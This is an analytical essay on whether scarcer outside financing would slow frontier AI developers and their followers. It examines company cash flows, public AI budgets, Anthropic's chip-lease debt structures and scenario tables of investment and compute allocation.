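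Tencent was in a stronger position. In 2024, its games, advertising and payments businesses generated about 259 billion yuan, and its capital expenditure was about 77 billion. In November 2025, its managers said that capital expenditure for the year would be lower than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. Tencent also had enough cash to put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026.

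ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private and publishes no full accounts. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it was on course for a profit of about $50 billion that year. Profit differs from operating cash flow, so ByteDance's row in the table is only a rough guide. The Financial Times reported at about the same time that ByteDance planned capital expenditure of 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) for 2026, with roughly half for AI chips. On these figures, ByteDance could pay for its whole build-out from its earnings, unlike Amazon.

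The estimates of $3.3 billion and $14 billion start from American budgets, so a Chinese company that bought its chips at domestic prices would need more. The lower estimates, based on Z.ai's budget, already reflect Chinese conditions.

### Publicly funded models

Any large government could tax or borrow enough to pay for a follower. Governments have set aside much less than that for models.

India's cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees, or about $1.25 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The money covers five years and also pays for training courses, data sets and support for start-ups. South Korea's sovereign model project, which started in 2025, has about 530 billion won, or $380 million, to spend by the end of 2027. The table compares each program's average yearly budget with the low estimates for a follower that can learn from leaders.

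| Public budget | Yearly amount | Cover for a one-year lag ($0.2 billion) | Cover for a four-month lag ($0.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's sovereign model project | $0.15 billion | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| India's whole AI mission | $0.25 billion | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| All AI spending proposed by South Korea's government for 2026 | $7 billion | 35 | 8 |

The last row shows how much depends on political priorities. South Korea's government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026. A tenth of that would pay for a lean follower, but most of the money was for other purposes, such as getting industry to use AI more widely.

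The South Korean project also divides its money. In August 2025 the government chose five teams and promised them chips, data and help with recruitment, aiming to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to drop the weaker teams at regular intervals. LG's K-EXAONE came first in the opening round in January 2026. It scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, when the best models scored about 50, and ranked seventh among open-weight models. The leading open-weight models were several months behind the frontier, so K-EXAONE was even further behind.

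The government removed Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, from the contest because its model reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. Such a rule supports national independence, but it also prevents the teams from making some of the savings that keep other followers close to the frontier. South Korea therefore has to spend closer to the high estimates, but its budget is below even the low ones.

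India gave its largest early award to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bangalore, which received the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months, worth about $36 million at $2 per chip-hour. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters and said that it beat DeepSeek's R1 on most benchmarks. R1 was 13 months old by then and had come out about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, so by Sarvam's own comparison its model was up to 17 months behind the frontier. The formula based on Z.ai's budget predicts a lag of about 21 months for $36 million a year. Sarvam did slightly better than that, though it also had money from private investors.

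Switzerland's Apertus is harder to explain by a lack of money. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, all of them in use for every token, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training Apertus took almost twice as much compute as pre-training DeepSeek-V3, and would have cost about $10 million at V3's cost per FLOP. Yet Apertus was much weaker than V3, which was nine months older. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, its base model did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was more than 13 months old and had not been Meta's best model even at release.

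The Swiss team published Apertus's training data and methods, respected website owners' requests not to use their text, and included more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. These choices somewhat lowered its scores on standard tests. DeepSeek's V3 also had a more efficient design, which uses only a small share of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek had spent far more on research before the final run. A government can therefore buy a large training run for a modest sum and still not get near the frontier.

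All three programmes spent less than the estimated minimum for a close follower, and all three produced models further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models. No government has yet publicly spent that minimum every year, so it is unknown whether that would be enough to stay close.

### Rich developers that fell behind

Companies provide better evidence on whether money is enough, because several have had ample cash and still fallen behind. Meta is the best-known case. In mid-2024 its Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, and the company's operating cash flow that year was about $91 billion. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models. Neither was a reasoning model, although OpenAI had shown seven months earlier what such models could do. Artificial Analysis rated the stronger one, Maverick, below an updated version of DeepSeek's V3. Meta postponed the release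 of Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

DeepSeek got ahead of Meta with a small fraction of its cash, so money can't explain the difference. Meta focused on building larger versions of a familiar kind of model while others moved to reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Apple's operating cash flow was about $111 billion in the year to September 2025, a cover of 8 for a $14 billion programme and more than 120 for the cheapest one. In January 2026, after delays to a new version of Siri, Apple agreed to base its models on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. The reported fee is more than Z.ai spends on research and development, so Apple had the money for a lean programme of its own but preferred to buy access to a leader's technology.

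Tencent made a similar choice in early 2025. It had been developing its own Hunyuan models for years, but it put DeepSeek's R1 into its chatbot and its messaging service, WeChat.

Amazon's own models have also lagged. In December 2026, its Ergo was nearly twice as far behind the frontier on the Progress Index as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon generates about as much operating cash in eight days as Moonshot raised in its July funding round. But Amazon has less need to develop the best model, since it owns part of Anthropic and sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Z.ai. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two to three years, with most companies using several. Amazon would profit from such a market even if none of the models were its own.

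Government funding has had similarly uneven results. In September 2023, a research institute funded by Abu Dhabi's government released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open-weight models. Training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 a little over a year later. Abu Dhabi could easily have paid for larger successors, but the institute turned mainly to smaller models, and Chinese laboratories took the lead among open-weight developers.

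These cases weaken the third premise of the capital argument. Apple, Amazon and Tencent could all pay for a follower, but they had profitable alternatives, so some companies that can pay will choose not to. Meta did try, but it chose the wrong approach despite having enough money.

Meta had enough money to try again. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new AI laboratory. Its Muse Spark model nearly caught up with the frontier in April 2026. In October Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" in the company's third-quarter results. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) described the launch as an important test of the company's investments.

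*Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full, a subscription-only version of Meta's model, scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Muse Wonder Full may rank differently on other tests, as Kimi K3 did.

Meta took 18 months to recover after releasing Llama 4. Its capital expenditure in the last 12 of those months was about $108 billion, though much of that was for advertising systems, other products and future capacity. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta is also moving money from its loss-making virtual reality business into AI. Meta could rely on its advertising revenue to pay for its next model, whereas a start-up whose model had disappointed as badly would have had to persuade investors to fund another.

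## Whether tighter capital markets would bind only the largest runs

A few large companies, and perhaps a few dozen very rich people, could pay for a model programme without investors or lenders. Scarcer outside money would hold back the developers that depend on it, and these are not always the ones with the largest training runs. Alphabet could pay for its models from its own business, while MiniMax builds much smaller ones with investors' money. The capital argument's conclusion that scarcer outside money would hold back only the very largest runs therefore does not follow.

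### A binding constraint

A limit is binding if loosening or tightening it would change what somebody does. Suppose a laboratory has $100 million to rent chips at $2 an hour, and suppliers can offer it 30 million chip-hours. It can use the smaller of two amounts:

chip-hours used = min(budget ÷ price, chip-hours on offer)

The laboratory's budget would pay for 50 million hours, but it can get only enough chips for 30 million, so chip supply is the binding constraint. If investors withdraw $30 million, the laboratory can still afford 35 million hours and doesn't have to cut any work. If they withdraw $60 million, it can afford only 20 million hours and has to cut a third of its work. Money becomes the binding constraint once the budget drops below $60 million, the cost of 30 million hours.

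A price rise can also make money the constraint, even if nobody cuts the budget. If a shortage doubles the rent to $4 an hour, the original $100 million buys only 25 million hours. DeepSeek had this problem with Chinese chip prices.

### How other companies borrow for Anthropic

Anthropic's finances are unusually well documented because it published its accounts and many of its contracts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Other companies borrow to buy and build the property and equipment that Anthropic will rent.

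Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of this debt. The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs.
3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and AI XPV Platform buys it and leases it to Anthropic.
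4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a chip company that profits from sales of TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers what the lenders of $30 billion have still lost, up to a reported $29 billion.

The lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion have no such protection, and they get their money back only after the others.

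| Part of the debt | Amount | Does Broadcom back it? | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Yes | 1 point above US government bonds |
| A2 | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

The A2 debt would cost $660 million more a year at the unprotected rate. Broadcom's promise saves at most that much on this debt, because the A2 lenders also accept a lower rate for being repaid first.

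A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Companies set up for five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders still see risk. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75% interest despite Google's support, perhaps because construction could run late.

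Suppliers also finance Anthropic directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on chips. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it in cash. The rate is 9%, or 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. After two years, $10 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $11.9 billion at 9% and $12.9 billion at 13%.

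Google has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion more, and Amazon has promised up to $15 billion. Part of Google's money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Amazon's becomes available in steps as computing capacity arrives (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Google could delay that part of its funding just when other investors were also losing confidence.

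### Whether finance limits the leaders today

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be what immediately limits the leading AI companies' computing. Anthropic announced its $50 billion plan in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion, but it still found lenders. Some accepted Anthropic's own promise to pay, with only the chips as collateral.

The opposite view appears in a sponsored article that The Information published under the headline "Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck". It covers a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which all borrow heavily to rent out chips. The executives said lenders worry that chips lose value quickly and that there are few large customers. But Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said capital markets would always finance contracts with highly creditworthy customers. Charles Fisher of Lambda thought the difficulty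 could be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because data centres take years to build and demand arrives much faster.

The two sides disagree less than the headline suggests, since both describe a market in which money is easy to raise if a company with strong credit backs the payments, and harder to raise otherwise. Anthropic had to rely on Broadcom's and Google's credit, and only 13% of the debt for its chips is backed solely by its own promise to pay. It's unclear how far this arrangement can grow. Apollo (2026) announced that the Broadcom platform was designed for more than 20 gigawatts. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of it unless later lenders needed less protection.

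Credit became harder to get after Epoch AI published its analysis in August. By the autumn, several large banks had become more careful about lending to data-centre projects, according to Dong's *Banks Retreat and Bonds Sell at a Discount*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. CleanSpark, which is building a data centre for Meta, had to sell $2.3 billion of bonds at a discount even though the bonds paid 7.875% interest. All four risky data-centre bonds sold since July went at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them, but no major deal had collapsed.

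QTS, a data-centre company backed by the investment firm Blackstone, wanted to borrow about $800 million but settled for about $300 million because it refused to pay a higher rate, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Financing constrained QTS, at least at the rate it was willing to pay. Elon Musk went further in October, writing that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for AI data-centre companies without substantial other revenue.

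Equity investors were much more willing. In November Anthropic sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record, and arranged to raise another $26 billion privately. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026), Anthropic increased the number of shares on offer by about 19% and priced them above its original range, although other AI companies' shares had recently come under pressure.

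Anthropic could now get through a year or more of tight capital markets. It had $131 billion on hand before the offering, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it should have about $238 billion after it. Of its $895.4 billion in commitments, it expects to pay only $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The cash would cover those payments more than three times over, even without revenue.

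Anthropic's suppliers are more exposed to tighter capital markets than Anthropic itself. About $213.8 billion of its commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding its own financing, or belong to contracts that can end early. Anthropic warned investors that if suppliers' funding dried up, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Only $4.3 billion of these payments are due in the year to September 2027. So finance doesn't seem to limit Anthropic today, but a long funding shortage could reduce the computing it receives from late 2027 onwards.

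### What a squeeze would do to investment

On Epoch AI's trends, the five largest American builders of data centres were investing all of their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, with investment growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%. If they lost all access to outside money and had no savings, investment could grow only as fast as cash flow:

investment as a share of trend after n years = (1.23 ÷ 1.70)ⁿ

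This gives 72% after one year and 52% after two. The next table sets today's investment at 100 and adds a milder case, in which the companies can still raise half the outside money they need.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment on trend | 100 | 170 | 289 |
| Operating cash flow | 100 | 123 | 151 |
| Outside money needed to stay on trend | 0 | 47 | 138 |
| Investment with half of that money | 100 | 147 (86% of trend) | 220 (76%) |
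| Investment with none of it | 100 | 123 (72%) | 151 (52%) |

Investment keeps rising in every case. Tighter capital markets would slow data centre construction without stopping it, and savings would soften the effect further.

The result also depends on whether investment would otherwise have stayed on trend, which analysts don't expect. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the largest cloud companies' investment at $777 billion in 2026, with consensus forecasts of about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and $1.2 trillion for 2028. If investment followed the trend of 70% growth a year, it would reach $2.2 trillion by 2028. With no outside money, it would grow 23% a year and reach about $1.2 trillion. Losing all outside money would therefore halve investment by 2028 compared with the trend, but compared with the forecast it would lower investment by about 13% in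 2027 and hardly at all in 2028. Forecasts two years ahead are rough, but anyone who hopes tighter capital markets will slow investment should say whether they mean relative to the trend or to the forecast.

The stock of working chips would shrink less than new investment, because old chips keep running. If investment has grown 70% a year for a long time and nobody retires equipment, total past spending is about 2.4 times the latest year's. Without outside money, the total would be 89% of trend after one year and 74% after two. If chips also become 30% more cost-effective each year, recent purchases count for more, and the figures drop to 85% and 67%.

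### Which computing a developer would cut

A developer that gets less compute than it planned for can choose what to cut. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. So out of every 100 units of compute, a leading developer might plan to use 30 for customers, 7 for final training runs, and 63 for experiments and other research.

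If tighter capital markets left the developer with 74 units, the two-year figure above, it could still serve every customer and complete every final run by cutting other research from 63 units to 37. The largest run would then be among the last things it cut, contrary to the capital argument.

A leading developer could protect its largest runs for some time, even if they kept growing. The cost of the most expensive runs has roughly doubled each year. If the developer's total computing power grew only as fast as the stock of chips under tighter capital markets, final runs would use 13% of it after two years and 29% after four.

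Cutting experiments can protect the largest run only up to a point. A large run needs many connected chips at the same time, so cutting experiments elsewhere can't make up for a data centre that hasn't been built. Researchers also use experiments to find better algorithms. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that progress depends on research compute, a leader that cuts experiments to protect its largest run will still have a weaker model a year or two later.

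Contracts also affect the choice. Zinner reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, about $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the computing, so it would gain little by leaving those chips idle. It can more easily drop the capacity it rents from SpaceX, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month once it is all running. After the first months of 2027, either side can end those agreements on 90 days' notice.

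Anthropic already moves computing power between uses and schedules training around customers' peak hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. A company short of cash would have a strong reason to favour paying customers over research.

### Followers have investors too

Most followers that specialise in AI rely more on outside money than the leaders do. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined yearly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. By their count, every other company that mainly develops models was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, still depend on investors to fund most of their research.

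Lenders would probably abandon weaker borrowers first. A banker told The Information, according to Dong, that investors who had accepted inexperienced developers and long construction times could now earn similar returns on safer bonds. The extra interest that large cloud companies pay over government bonds had risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point during the year. By borrowing heavily, the strongest companies can also make borrowing harder for everyone else. Large cloud companies had sold almost $160 billion of bonds by then, and the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, cited this as one reason for rising interest rates.

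Tighter capital markets could constrain a follower that spends $600 million a year well before they constrain Alphabet. But many followers raised money while it was plentiful. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July, and DeepSeek has raised far more. At Z.ai's current rate of spending, Moonshot's $3.5 billion would last more than five years, or a little over two if that rate tripled every year.

Followers also raise money from different investors. The recent tightening affects American and international loans and bonds for data centres, while the leading Chinese laboratories raise most of their money by selling shares to Chinese companies and funds, some of them state-owned. A crash in American financial markets might therefore hurt Chinese laboratories less than American start-ups, unless Chinese investors pulled back at the same time.

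### Slower leaders and the lag

If a squeeze slowed the leaders but spared a self-funded follower, how much the follower caught up would depend on how fast its own budget grew. Suppose a follower spends a tenth as much as a leader, training efficiency triples every year, and the leader's budget has also been tripling every year. By the formula used earlier for a fixed lag, the follower is 13 months behind. The table shows its lag two years later.

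| Growth of the follower's budget | Leader's budget keeps tripling | Leader's budget grows 23% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | 25 months |
| One third a year, as at Z.ai | 21 months | 20 months |
| Threefold a year | 13 months | 5 months |

A follower with a flat budget gains nothing on this measure. After two years it has only just reached the level the leader had when the squeeze began, and the leader reached that level on the same date in both columns. A follower that keeps tripling its budget gains eight months, but few could fund that from their own money for long.

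The formula also assumes that followers learn nothing from leaders. In practice, they save money by copying methods and training on stronger models' answers. A follower that relied entirely on the leader would slow down with it and stay the same number of months behind. One that relied less on the leader would close part of the gap, but it would save less as it approached the frontier because it would have less left to copy.

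Tighter capital markets would then slow the best followers too, though probably later and by less than the leaders. That is a problem for the capital argument, which implies that everyone below the top would carry on as before. It also suggests that a financial brake could work better than that argument allows, because self-funded followers that had been copying for years would have to show they could invent before they could take over the work that leaders gave up.

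### Chips, power and skilled people

Money might matter little if something else is limiting developers. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it could serve. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds that Anthropic depends for chips on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and could put their own needs first.

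If chip factories are selling everything they can make, a moderate tightening of capital markets would affect who gets the chips more than how many are made. If a start-up cancelled an order, a company with its own cash would buy the chips instead. Total computing power would fall only if the tightening were severe enough to leave chips unsold. Short of that, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could gain computing power that would otherwise have gone to developers that rely on investors.

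Electricity can be just as hard to get. Oracle recently told the developer of its New Mexico data centre that delays in the power supply should excuse it from some obligations, although lenders had already agreed to provide $18 billion for the project. Global Data Center Hub regards power as the binding limit in Anthropic's plans. Some of Anthropic's power and building contracts run for 20 years, while the leases on chips from Broadcom run for five. Finance matters here as well, because a power plant needs a buyer who will still be paying long after the first chips are obsolete. If lenders doubted Anthropic's ability to pay for two decades, the plant's developer couldn't borrow to build it.

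Financial caution can also cause a shortage of computing. Anthropic has to order most of its computing 12 to 18 months in advance, without knowing what customers will want. Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, because the company could go bankrupt if demand fell short, and has signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term. Anthropic was therefore short of chips in 2026 partly because it had chosen not to risk more money, a choice that easier finance might have changed.

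American export controls limit Chinese followers more than the supply of money does, though more money lets them pay the high chip prices that the controls cause. The main limit on a company like Meta in 2025 was its choice of approach, not money or chips. Tighter capital markets could even help such a company by making it easier to hire researchers from start-ups that had run out of cash.

### Cheap chips after a slump

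A slump could lower the cost of following for anyone who still had money. Heavy buying by Anthropic and OpenAI probably pushed up chip rents in early 2026, and rents might drop again if that buying stopped. Computing accounts for almost three-quarters of a lean follower's spending on research compute and staff. If rents halved, a programme that costs $630 million a year would cost about $400 million, or the same budget would pay for twice as much computing.

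Several things could keep prices up. Anthropic must keep paying for chips under its long contracts, so it would have no reason to release them cheaply. Manufacturers could produce less. Robbins said that Nvidia chips several generations old still earned good returns, though his company owns many chips and benefits if lenders believe this.

Forced sales are the most likely source of bargains on chips. CNFOL's *Trillion-Dollar Debt Meets High-Interest Refinancing* (2026), which cites BloombergNEF, reports that tens of billions of dollars of data-centre debt will mature within months and that developers may have to refinance it at much higher rates. If some developers failed, lenders would take over the chips and might sell or rent them quickly. American followers with cash could benefit most, since Chinese followers would still face export controls. Many of Anthropic's chips are TPUs, and buyers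 used to Nvidia's software would need time to adapt to them.

### What would change for each kind of actor

How much tighter capital markets would constrain an organization depends more on how much outside money it needs, and how soon, than on the size of its training runs. If credit and share sales became unavailable at the end of 2026 while revenue held steady, the effects would probably be as follows.

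| Actor | What would change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre developers and small cloud companies | They would delay or cancel projects, and some would fail | Within months |
| Anthropic | It would receive less new computing and cut experiments before its largest runs | Mostly from late 2027 |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | They would build fewer data centres but could keep paying for models | Within a year |
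| Microsoft | Little, while its business still generates more cash than it invests | Later than the other three |
| Followers that rely on investors, such as MiniMax and Moonshot | They would cut research and fall further behind, or look for a buyer | When their cash runs out |
| Followers with a rich founder or parent | Little at first, and they might get cheaper chips | Later, as the leaders they learn from slow down |
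| Governments | Little, unless they chose to rescue a national developer | Depends on politics |

Tighter capital markets would do much more harm if revenue fell at the same time. Anthropic's payments to suppliers are largely fixed, but many of its customers can use less or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use. Self-funded companies would suffer too, because their money comes from customers. If Meta's operating cash flow fell by more than 60%, as Alibaba's did during its 2025 price war, Meta would still have about $50 billion a year, more than three times the cost of a $14 billion model programme.
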